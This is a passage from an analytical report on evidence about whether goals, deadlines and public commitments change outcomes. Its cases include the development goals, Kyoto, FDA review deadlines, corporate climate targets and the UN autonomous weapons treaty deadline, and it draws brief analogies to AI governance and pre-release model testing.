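The CFC-11 case would be the hardest to repeat with AI. A factory that makes a banned gas leaves evidence in air that anyone can sample from another country, but a company can train or run a forbidden model inside a data centre without leaving a comparable trace. Inspectors would need access to the computers, and even that would give less assurance than watching rockets being destroyed at the plant in Kentucky, because a developer that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere.

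Substitutes are also less certain to help with AI than they were with CFCs, which could be replaced without giving up refrigeration. A ban on AI that deceives its users might work similarly, because customers would probably be happy with an honest system if developers could reliably build one. But a developer that gives up AI that can improve itself may have nothing comparable to offer investors, and a government that expects a military advantage from such a system has even less reason to accept a substitute.

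## Studies that estimate what a target or deadline changed

Governments met the Millennium Development Goal target for drinking water five years early and missed the one for child deaths. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) compared both results with the trends of the 1990s. In 2015, about 99 million fewer people had an improved water source than if the earlier trend had continued, while millions of children were alive who would have died at the earlier rate. Access to water was already growing fast enough in 2000 to meet the target, so meeting it doesn't show that the target had any effect. The target for child deaths may have helped, even though governments missed it.

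To measure what a target changed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest way is to extend the old trend and compare it with what happened, but this attributes the effects of everything else that changed around the same time to the target. Comparing countries that made a commitment with similar countries that didn't is better, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The Millennium Development Goals can't be studied this way because nearly every government adopted them.

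### The Millennium Development Goals

McArthur and Rasmussen calculated how fast each developing country was improving before the goals and projected that pace to 2015. On average, the annual decline in child mortality sped up by more than two percentage points in both low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa. In a hypothetical country where 100 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2001, speeding up the decline from 1.5 to 3.5 percent a year would lower the 2015 figure from 81 to 61.

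In the journal version of their paper, McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) estimated that faster progress saved 20.9 to 30.3 million lives, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows how outcomes differed from the earlier trends. The breakdown of deaths comes from Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, and the figures for poverty, sanitation, water and hunger come from the paper's 2017 version.

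| Outcome | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Child deaths | 9.7–18.7 million fewer |
| Deaths from HIV/AIDS | 7.7 million fewer |
| Deaths from tuberculosis | 3.2 million fewer |
| Maternal deaths | 0.4–0.7 million fewer |
| Children who finished primary school | At least 74 million more |
| People in extreme poverty (2013) | 471 million fewer |
| People with improved sanitation | 19 million more |
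| People with an improved water source | 99 million fewer |
| Undernourished people | 169 million more |

The range for child deaths depends on which earlier trend is assumed to have continued without the goals. The higher figure uses the average pace from 1990 to 2000. The lower one uses only 1996 to 2001, when deaths were already falling faster. It is just over half the higher figure because it excludes the effect of a change that began before the goals existed.

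Both trends also include some of the worst years of the AIDS epidemic in Africa, and the epidemic might have eased without the goals. Effective drug treatment for HIV had become standard in rich countries by 1997, so the estimate for HIV depends on how far treatment would have spread to poor countries without them. McArthur and Rasmussen state that they did not test whether the goals caused any of these changes. McArthur discloses that he had managed the UN project that drew up the plan for achieving the goals.

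Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year in which progress changed pace. He took 19 of the goals' indicators, with yearly data from 1990 to 2010, and fitted a trend line that could bend once:

log(y) = a + bT + cD + dP

Here y is the indicator, T is the year, D switches from 0 to 1 when the line bends, P counts the years since the bend, and d is the change in pace. Friedman tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the year of the bend and kept the one that fitted best. Testing 17 years makes it more likely that a bend will appear by chance, so he counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.05/17, or about 0.003.

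With all developing countries included, ten indicators showed no change of pace, six sped up in 2000 or earlier, two slowed down and one sped up after 2000. That one was the burden of debt payments, the only indicator that improved faster after 2000 in all four versions of the analysis. Infant mortality, child mortality, HIV prevalence and output per worker had all changed pace by 2000. Friedman also checked nine indicators that the goals didn't cover, such as crop production and military spending, and most showed no change.

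Friedman suggests that the Millennium goals collected targets the UN had been promoting for years. The 1990 World Summit for Children, for example, had set ten-year goals for children's health and education. So earlier dated promises may explain some of the progress credited to the Millennium goals, though his method can't separate the effects of those promises from the effects of economic growth or new medicines.

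His line can also bend only once, so if child deaths began to fall faster in 1997 and faster again in 2004, he would find only the bend that fitted better. The UN's child mortality figures are estimates smoothed across years, so the exact timing of a bend is uncertain. His finding conflicts less with McArthur and Rasmussen's than it first appears, since they also find a much smaller effect when they start from the late 1990s.

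*Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, covers 129 developing countries. In the author's account, the goals should have led governments to raise health spending and expand immunisation, safe water and sanitation, which would then have reduced child deaths. Child mortality fell faster after 2000, but the study found no sign that the goals had changed the trend across the whole sample.

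An effect through foreign aid is more plausible. *Seven million lives saved* reports that inflation-adjusted aid for health nearly tripled, from $10.9 billion in 2000 to more than $30 billion a year in 2011–2013. This money paid for much of the new treatment, though donors might have given some of it anyway.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

Since governments adopted the next set of goals in 2015, progress has slowed more often than it has sped up. Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi (2024), in *How is the world doing on the SDGs?*, compared countries' rates of progress before and after that year. Progress sped up on three indicators (new HIV infections, access to HIV treatment and access to electricity), kept roughly the same pace on eight and slowed on nine. Child mortality, the great success of the previous period, improved more slowly in 42 low- and middle-income countries and faster in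 only 20.

The pandemic explains only part of this, because Kharas and colleagues found that many shortfalls were visible before 2020. But the years before 2015 are also a demanding baseline. For example, a country that has already vaccinated most of its children must next reach those who live in remote areas or whose parents are reluctant, so progress may slow even if its government is trying harder.

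*Country-specific progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used more data, covering 117 indicators in 167 countries, each scored from 0 to 100 percent. The table groups the results by how well a country was doing on an indicator in 2015. The bottom row adds up the groups, and the total exceeds 100 because of rounding.

| Score in 2015 | Faster after 2015 | Slower after 2015 | No change |
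|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 50–70% | 9% | 11% | 2% |
| 70–90% | 10% | 16% | 4% |
| All | 44% | 43% | 14% |

An even split between faster and slower progress is about what one would expect if the goals had no effect and rates of progress varied for other reasons. The better results at low scores may mean that the goals helped countries that were far behind, or only that a low score leaves more room to improve. Xing and colleagues describe the trends but don't try to identify their causes.

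Goals might change politics before they change outcomes. A team of 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021 for political effects, and found that the goals had mostly changed how people talk. Governments, cities and companies cited them often, and 176 countries had presented voluntary progress reviews at the UN. New laws were rare, and the team found little evidence that governments had redirected substantial funding. Governments tended to pick goals that matched their existing plans. Much of this literature consists of case studies, which show well how officials used the goals but are poor evidence of what would have happened without them.

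Later funding was no better. Development aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Sustainability Agenda* (2026). The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that the goals required revolutionary change and did not produce it. It notes that the target for extreme poverty in 2030 was zero, but the forecast was already 6.5 percent of the world's population before the pandemic, which raised it only to 6.8 percent.

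### Kyoto's emission limits

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only some countries, so researchers can use the others as a comparison group. Several have used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries without limits, chosen so that its emissions before the treaty closely match those of a country with a limit. The estimated effect is the gap between the country's emissions and the mix's after the treaty.

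Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a generalised version of this method to the industrialised countries. According to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, those that ratified the treaty emitted about 7 percent less than they would have without it. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used data on countries and American states to study the major emitters, and found very little evidence that the limits had reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

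These results conflict less than they seem to. Emissions in a single country move with the weather, the economy and fuel prices, so a 7 percent reduction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary forecasting error. Averaging across many countries can reveal an effect that can't be detected in any one of them, but it depends more on finding good comparisons. Most rich countries had limits, so the countries left for comparison were mostly poorer and growing faster. In an earlier version of their paper, Almer and Winkler (2015) warned that such problems may invalidate results from more traditional statistical methods.

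Isaksen (2018), a paper on three older air pollution agreements, describes three ways estimates of a treaty's effect can mislead. Countries whose emissions are already falling may be more willing to join. Firms and governments may act before ratification, so the "before" period already includes some of the effect. The treaty may also affect the comparison countries.

Suppose a treaty limits emissions in one country but not in another, and each country emits 100 units. If a factory that emits 5 units moves from the first country to the second, their emissions become 95 and 105. A researcher who compares the two countries would conclude that the treaty had cut emissions by 10 units, even though the total is still 200.

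The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr counted the carbon in imported goods as well as domestic emissions. Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce the emissions caused by what people in those countries consumed, as the share from imports rose. Because countries chose whether to take on Kyoto limits, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which ones would. This method works only if governments that favor international courts don't also differ in their domestic climate policies, which is debatable.

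The Kyoto Protocol probably reduced emissions within some of the countries it covered, but probably reduced global emissions by less. Similarly, an AI treaty would reduce dangerous development less worldwide than in its member countries if some of that development moved to a country outside the treaty.

### National climate laws

Evidence on national laws is more favourable but doesn't isolate the effect of setting a deadline. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser studied climate laws in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They estimated in a 2020 paper that each new law reduced carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 0.78 percent a year during its first three years and by 1.79 percent after that. Acts of parliament had more effect than government orders, and laws worked better in countries with a strong rule of law. But they counted laws of all kinds, from renewable energy subsidies to long-term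 targets. Governments may also pass more laws when clean energy is getting cheaper or voters care more about the climate, either of which would reduce emissions anyway.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set an emissions target for 2050 and a series of five-year limits, called carbon budgets, on the way there. Britain met the first three, covering 2008 to 2022. But the financial crisis cut emissions at the start of that period and the pandemic cut them near the end, so meeting the budgets is weak evidence that they worked. The interim dates did require every government to deal with a limit due within a few years.

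### Deadlines for American regulators

The US Congress often sets deadlines for government agencies to issue rules. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 of these deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. The REAL ID Act of 2005, which set security standards for driving licences, originally had a compliance deadline in 2008, but repeated postponements moved enforcement to 7 May 2025.

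Rules might take even longer without deadlines. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, used the agendas of planned rules that federal agencies publish twice a year to examine this. Agencies finished rules with deadlines somewhat sooner, but were also more likely to issue them without the usual public comment. However, Congress doesn't set deadlines at random. It may set them for urgent rules that agencies would have hurried anyway, or for rules it expects an agency to resist. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that agencies sometimes never issue a required rule, and a study that times only finished rules would miss these cases.

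Agencies meet almost 80 percent of court-ordered deadlines, a much better record than for deadlines set by Congress, according to R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. When an agency misses a congressional deadline, often nobody has the legal right to sue, and Congress can do little except pass another law. A court-ordered deadline usually exists because an outside group has already sued, and that group continues to monitor the agency. Courts may also choose more realistic dates, since they hear from the agency first and the work is often well under way by then.

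The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can set nonbinding time frames or hard deadlines. Congress has occasionally added a consequence that takes effect by default if the agency misses the deadline. In 1984 it scheduled a series of bans on the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste, each to take effect on a set date unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards first. Companies that would normally welcome a delay now had a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued the last main set in May 1990, when the final ban was due. One case can't show how well such defaults work in general, but this one fits what bargaining theory predicts.

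### Drug reviews against the clock

Speed can come at the expense of quality. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States, charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency agreed to target dates for its reviews. Congress shortened the standard target to ten months in 1997 and kept a six-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

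No law requires the FDA to meet its review deadlines, but it promises to meet them for 90 percent of new drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Fees from drug companies also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines don't explain the whole drop.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, worked with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker to compare approval times for new drugs before and after the deadlines began, using drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the deadlines sped up approvals but that many drugs were approved just before the deadline. Since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the two months before a deadline, and 14 percent of them later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of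 216 other drugs, according to MM+M. The painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was one of the 97.

*News Briefs* reports that drugs the FDA approved after missing a deadline also had fewer problems than those it approved just before one. If the pattern arose because difficult drugs take longer to review, rather than because the FDA rushed, the drugs with the longest reviews should have had the most problems.

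The small numbers are a bigger concern. Fourteen percent of 97 is about 14 drugs, and 3 percent of 216 is six or seven. If four of the 14 belonged in the other group, the risk ratio would fall from more than four to about two. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA rejected the finding as soon as it appeared. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, FDA staff argued that the data contained errors and that the pattern did not hold up in the agency's own records. Carpenter's group reran the analysis with corrected data and still found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues found the same link in a larger study, along with signs that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of deliberation.

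Even if the link is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because useful drugs also reached patients sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the new system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter's group as arguing that, with more staff and less reliance on deadlines, the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently without the added risk.

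People who test an AI model shortly before its launch date face similar pressure, and possibly more. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a reviewer who needs another month can take it, even if that means missing the target. But if a company will release a model on a set day unless its testers object, the release goes ahead by default when tests are unfinished. A decision deadline is safer when the model stays unreleased until someone makes the decision.

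### Which goals show an effect

Most of the Millennium targets had the same deadline, so the date can't explain why progress sped up on child survival and schooling but not on access to water. Health had new money, treatments that worked and organisations whose job was to deliver them. The same combination may explain why two of the three indicators that sped up after 2015 concern HIV. McArthur and Rasmussen similarly ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for the results on hunger and sanitation.

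The environmental goals did worst. Only 37 of 150 countries improved their trend in forest cover during the Millennium Development Goals period, most of them only slightly, and the SDG Transformation Center finds that progress on ocean and land life has stagnated since 2015. Kyoto's limits applied to individual countries and carried a penalty. The favourable studies estimate that these limits cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent, not counting emissions from imported goods.

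Nearly all of these estimates measure the combined effect of promises, money, monitoring and publicity. Only the research on regulators compares similar tasks with and without a deadline. It shows the clearest effect on speed, probably because an agency can meet a deadline simply by making a decision, even a bad one made under pressure.

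## Credibility before the date and accountability after it

Many climate promises fall due in 2030, 2035 or around 2050, so nobody knows yet whether governments and companies will keep them. Investors and other governments have to decide now which ones to believe. Researchers have tried to help by asking insiders what they expect and by checking whether a country has the laws and policies its target would need.

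### What climate insiders expect

In 2022 David Victor of the University of California San Diego published a survey with Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg of the University of Kassel. Dannenberg had also run the pledge-and-review experiments with Barrett. The survey covered 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries, according to Bloomberg's *The Most Ambitious Climate Plans Are Also the Most Credible* (2022). The respondents, who had all registered for UN climate conferences, judged how ambitious each Paris pledge was given the country's economic strength, and whether the country would comply.

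The main ranking in UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* covered eight countries and the European Union. The EU came first for both ambition and credibility, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil came last for credibility, and only Saudi Arabia ranked below them for ambition.

Respondents also rated their own countries. The researchers promised anonymity and grouped these answers by continent to encourage frankness. North Americans were the most pessimistic about their own countries' pledges, so national pride can't have distorted every answer.

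Respondents found the boldest pledges the most credible. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, a commentary from the research team, argues that this refutes the common fear that governments would make big voluntary pledges they never intended to keep. The survey is weaker evidence than that, because the same people rated both boldness and credibility, and a respondent who admired a government may have rated it higher on both. Bloomberg reported that bold voluntary pledges are more credible than modest binding ones, but Paris pledges are all non-binding, so the survey had no binding ones to compare them with.

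Emissions projections suggest a different pattern. Seven members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their 2030 pledges with existing policies, and nine are off track or uncertain, according to *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*, a summary by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. As Rogelj noted, the countries on track tend to have easy targets. Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures of ambition. A pledge can be ambitious relative to a country's wealth but easy to meet if its emissions were about to fall anyway.

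Victor and his colleagues also tested what explained the ratings. Pledges tended to be rated more credible in countries with stable, capable government institutions. Income from fossil fuels and exposure to climate damage, which many scholars had expected to matter, made no significant difference. Experts from wealthy countries said their governments acted mainly because of climate change, while most others cited cleaner air and economic growth. Governments with such domestic reasons to act need less pressure from abroad.

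The experts answered in 2020, when Donald Trump was president and the American pledge was four years old. Lumkowsky said in Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the United States might have scored a little higher under Joe Biden. The country has since left the Paris Agreement again, which fits its low rating, but one correct guess isn't enough to show how well such experts forecast in general.

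A newer survey, OECD's *The added value of the Paris Agreement*, asked experts to compare the world with and without the agreement. Experts outside government scored the priority given to cutting emissions in 2024 at 0.65 with the agreement and 0.45 without it. For 2030, they expected 0.76 with it and 0.52 without it. These experts believe the agreement matters and will matter slightly more by 2030. But nobody can check the figures for a world without it, and many people who work on climate policy would like to think it has helped.

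### Rating national net-zero targets

A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. In 2023 Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, rated national net-zero targets by asking three questions:

- Is the target legally binding?
- Does the country have a credible plan for reaching it?
- Do its current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade?

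The European Union passed all three tests, so its target was rated "higher confidence". About 90 percent of the targets received "lower" or "much lower" confidence ratings because their countries did worse on at least one test. Only 12 of the 35 targets were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate*.

Writing a target into law wasn't enough for a good rating. Australia had done so, yet Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) lists it among the laggards, along with India and South Africa. All three had done fairly well in the expert survey, but that survey asked about pledges for the next decade, and a government may well keep such a pledge without having any plan for 2050.

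Rogelj and colleagues then projected global warming several times, each time counting more of the promises:

| Promises counted | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| None, only current policies | 2.6°C in 2100 |
| Net-zero targets with higher confidence | 2.4°C in 2100 |
| Those with lower confidence as well | 2.0°C in 2100 |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C in 2100 |
| All net-zero targets and all 2030 pledges | 1.7°C at the peak |

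If every country reached net zero on time, warming in 2100 would be 0.7°C lower than under current policies. The targets rated with higher confidence account for 0.2°C of that. Adding the lower-confidence targets, including those of China and the United States, the two largest emitters, contributes another 0.4°C. The most hopeful projection therefore depends heavily on promises that the raters doubted.

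These are middle estimates. If countries kept only the higher-confidence targets, there would be a one-in-ten chance of 3.2°C of warming. Four alternative versions of the model gave results up to 0.4°C higher.

The ratings are also not probabilities. Most of the targets are decades away, so nobody can yet check whether countries with higher ratings meet their targets more often. A later government can repeal a law or drop a plan, a risk described by the theory of time inconsistency. A low rating does not prove bad faith, either. Rogelj and colleagues point out that targets naturally come before the policies to meet them, and that a government shows no extra ambition by promising something already certain to happen.

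The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report updates the projections but doesn't sort the targets by credibility. It projects 2.1°C of warming instead of 2.6°C if countries reach net zero as well as delivering their pledges, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). A year earlier, the most optimistic figure in UNEP's key messages (2025) was 1.9°C. IIASA attributes the worse outlook to changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Rogelj was a lead author of one of the report's chapters, so the report isn't an independent check on his earlier work.

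### Company targets that ended in 2020

Many companies set emissions targets for 2020, and the results are now known. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu traced 1,041 firms that had reported such a target to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. Together the firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5 percent of the world total.

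The researchers kept only substantial targets. Each had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80 percent of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent. They then sorted the firms using what each had last told CDP:

| Outcome | How a target qualified | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The firm reported that it had reached the target | 633 | 61% |
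| Failed | The firm still reported on the target in 2021 but had not reached it | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | The firm stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 | 31% |

A firm with several targets counted as having failed if it missed any of them. But a firm that reached one target and stopped mentioning another counted as successful, which makes the results look a little better than they were. Leaving out firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether has the same effect. The firms also reported the data themselves, although those that failed had cut emissions less than those that reported success.

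Some of the 320 firms had replaced their 2020 target with a tougher one for a later year, and others had apparently dropped a target they were going to miss. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, because only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020. For firms that had promised a cut in total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could compare each firm's forgotten target with its later disclosed emissions, and they found that 63 percent of these firms would have missed the target.

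If that share held for all 320 firms, about 200 of them missed their targets, in addition to the 88 known failures. The true failure rate would then be about 28 percent instead of 8 percent. This estimate is rough because firms that promised to cut emissions per unit of output may have done better or worse.

Targets often disappeared where they were hard to meet. In the energy industry, only two firms admitted failure, but about 39 percent let their targets disappear. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public. They also raise the possibility that firms in other countries claim success on weaker evidence.

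### Who noticed the failures

Twelve firms issued a press release about reaching their target, and none issued one about missing it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missed". Readers of the rest would have had to compare the old target with the new figures to discover the failure.

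The media covered three of the 88 failures, all at firms that had admitted them. The government in the earlier example kept its pledge only if the chance of punishment was above one in three, which is about ten times the chance that one of these failures even reached the news.

Jiang and colleagues looked for several kinds of punishment. To test for punishment by investors, they measured how far a firm's share price moved beyond what the wider market would explain, over the three days around each date when the results became known. Those dates included 11 October 2021, when CDP gave investors its data, and the dates of sustainability reports and news stories. They found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volume.

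They also compared how firms that missed their targets and firms that met them changed between earlier years and 2021. Missing a target led to no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment, no worse tone in media coverage and no lower environmental scores from the rating firms MSCI and Refinitiv. Investors who buy these scores may assume that a good score means a firm kept its promises.

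Jiang and colleagues tested whether investors had already reacted to signs of slow progress, forgave firms with ambitious goals, or made allowances for the pandemic. None of these explained the lack of punishment. The one exception they found was that firms that missed an unambitious target got lower environmental scores from MSCI.

The tests could have missed a small or slow response because there were only 88 failed firms and the data ended in 2021, within months of CDP's release. If a rating firm revised its scores the following year, the data would not include the change.

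Announcing a target, by contrast, brought rewards. In the years after firms announced their 2020 targets, media coverage of them on environmental issues became more favorable, and both rating firms gave them higher scores. Share prices did not react to announcements either, so the rewards came more from journalists and raters than from investors. The media covered the announcements of 89 firms but the results of only 51.

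The cases of Kraft Heinz and FedEx suggest that media attention matters. In roughly two weeks of trading after headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their shares fell about 6 and 4 percent, respectively, more than market movements would explain. Both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to show that the headlines caused this. But if they did, investors punished firms for being honest, while hundreds of others avoided trouble by saying nothing.

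Earlier research that Jiang and colleagues cite found that companies that miss an earnings target tend to suffer falling share prices and bad press, and that their chief executives may lose part of their bonus. Accounting rules define profit, and companies announce it on a day that investors know in advance, but emissions targets had no such rules or scheduled announcement.

### What firms do after promising net zero

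Companies have since made much longer-term promises. Among 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries, the number with a long-term net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) examined whether these firms had started to behave differently.

A firm might commit to a deadline just for show. It might mean the promise but delay spending until technology and government policy become clearer, because waiting has option value. Or a difficult goal might focus managers' attention and get them to act early.

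Dietz and Hastreiter matched each year's new adopters of targets with firms that had not yet adopted one but were similar in size, emissions, climate management, region and industry, and compared how the two groups changed. They used matching because emissions per unit of revenue fell by about 25 percent across the whole sample between 2019 and 2023, whether or not a firm had a target, and because better-managed firms were more likely to set one. A simple comparison over time would therefore be misleading.

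Adopters' emissions tended to fall slightly further, especially two to three years after the announcement, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. More carefully compiled emissions data for about 200 of the largest polluters suggested a bigger drop, but that estimate was also imprecise, and the sample was too small for matching.

The study also scored firms on 13 management practices, such as making a board member responsible for climate policy or linking executives' pay to it. Adopters improved on some of the more demanding practices but showed no lead on the basic ones, because firms without targets were catching up. The improvements often began before the firm announced its target, so some firms may have promised net zero because they had already started to change. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative".

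That is a fair summary, but the test came early, because most firms adopted their targets after 2019 and the emissions data end in 2023. That leaves little time to rebuild a steelworks or replace a power station. The management scores come from the Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led project that uses data collected by FTSE Russell, which sells indexes and data to investors. The authors' university helps design the scores. None of this gives the authors an obvious reason to play down the effect of targets, but the result would be more convincing if another team reproduced it using different scores.

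### Empty promises or poor records?

This evidence may mean that company targets are mostly symbolic. Firms get better scores for announcing a target and lose nothing measurable by missing it, so even a firm that doesn't intend to cut emissions has good reason to announce one. Jiang and colleagues also found that firms that set targets later than others tended to have worse environmental records. Companies may have noticed that nobody checks whether targets are met, or the better performers may simply have set theirs first.

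The other reading is that most firms meet their targets and the main problem is tracking. At least 61 percent of firms said they had reached their 2020 targets, and ambitious targets failed no more often than modest ones. Even firms whose targets disappeared cut their emissions at about the same rate, on average, as firms that met theirs.

For the 2020 targets, the second reading fits better. Purely symbolic promises should have failed far more often, unless the firms had promised only what they expected to happen anyway. They may have done so, because the study didn't compare them with firms that had no targets and so doesn't show how much they would have cut without them. Success was also most common in industries such as health care and finance, where emissions are low and cuts are relatively cheap, and least common in energy and materials. Firms seem to keep these promises when doing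 so costs little, so the 2020 record is a poor guide to whether they will keep net-zero promises that cost far more.

Better tracking would help under either reading, since it would expose the empty promises and give credit to firms that keep theirs.

### What a register of commitments would have to record

Jiang and colleagues recommend that firms disclose their targets and annual progress, announce the results on a set day as they do with profits, and face an institution that follows up on targets that vanish. A public register could do much of this. To avoid the problems in the 2020 data, each entry would need:

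- **The original promise.** This means the exact wording, starting level, unit and deadline, in a dated copy that the promiser can't edit.
- **Who is responsible.** The entry should name an office as well as a person, because the person may have left by the deadline.
- **Every change.** If a firm replaces a target, the old one should stay on the register next to the new one, with the reason for the change. Readers could then tell a tougher target from an abandoned one.
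- **What was likely without it.** A forecast made on the day of the promise would show whether the target asked for anything new.
- **How credible it looked.** If experts gave a probability of success in advance, others could later check how good their judgement was.
- **The result.** The promiser should report on a fixed day, and the entry should say who checked the figures.
- **What followed.** This covers any penalty, correction or new deadline.

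If a firm reports nothing by the due date, the register should also record that and count it as a miss until the firm proves otherwise. Without that rule, firms would still do better by not reporting than by admitting failure, as they did in 2020. The same rule would suit voluntary promises by AI developers, who can remove a commitment from a website without announcing it.

Whoever runs the register should not depend on fees from the firms in it, and should publish results in a form journalists can use without searching through hundreds of reports. Jiang and colleagues had to find and read the sustainability reports by hand to learn which firms had admitted failure, and few journalists have time for that.

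## Deadlines set for governments on AI

Several deadlines for governments to act on AI fell in 2026. There are too few for the kind of statistics that Jiang and colleagues compiled on companies, but we can see who set each deadline, who had to act and what happened.

### Autonomous weapons: a treaty by 2026

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force without human intervention. In his July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" banning weapons that work without human control and can't be used in compliance with the laws of war. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the recommendation, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the timeframe bold.

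Guterres repeated the date that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked governments to start negotiations and finish them by 2026. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on targets, the amount of force, and where, when and for how long the weapons operate. They also wanted a person to be able to step in and switch these weapons off.

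The Secretary-General can propose a date but can't bind any state to it. States were discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

In November 2023 the parties gave their expert group a softer deadline, to finish its work on autonomous weapons "preferably before the end of 2025", in a decision quoted by Stop Killer Robots. Because of the word "preferably", missing the date would not breach the decision. The group was still working when 2025 ended. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a UN General Assembly resolution from the 2025–26 session, called on the parties to work towards completing a set of "elements" for an instrument "with a view to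 future negotiations".

Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that governments would need to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the Secretary-General's deadline. Diplomats held informal consultations in New York in 2025, and Guterres sent them a message again calling for a binding instrument by 2026 (United Nations, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*). But the formal work stayed in the CCW.

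Later accounts of the deadline were less demanding. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, they gave no end date in the ICRC text and said only that negotiations "must begin now". In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Three years earlier, it had been the deadline for concluding them, and governments missed both.

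### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the one scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 was the last realistic chance to start negotiations that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028.

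On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" but did not say it had to be binding. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

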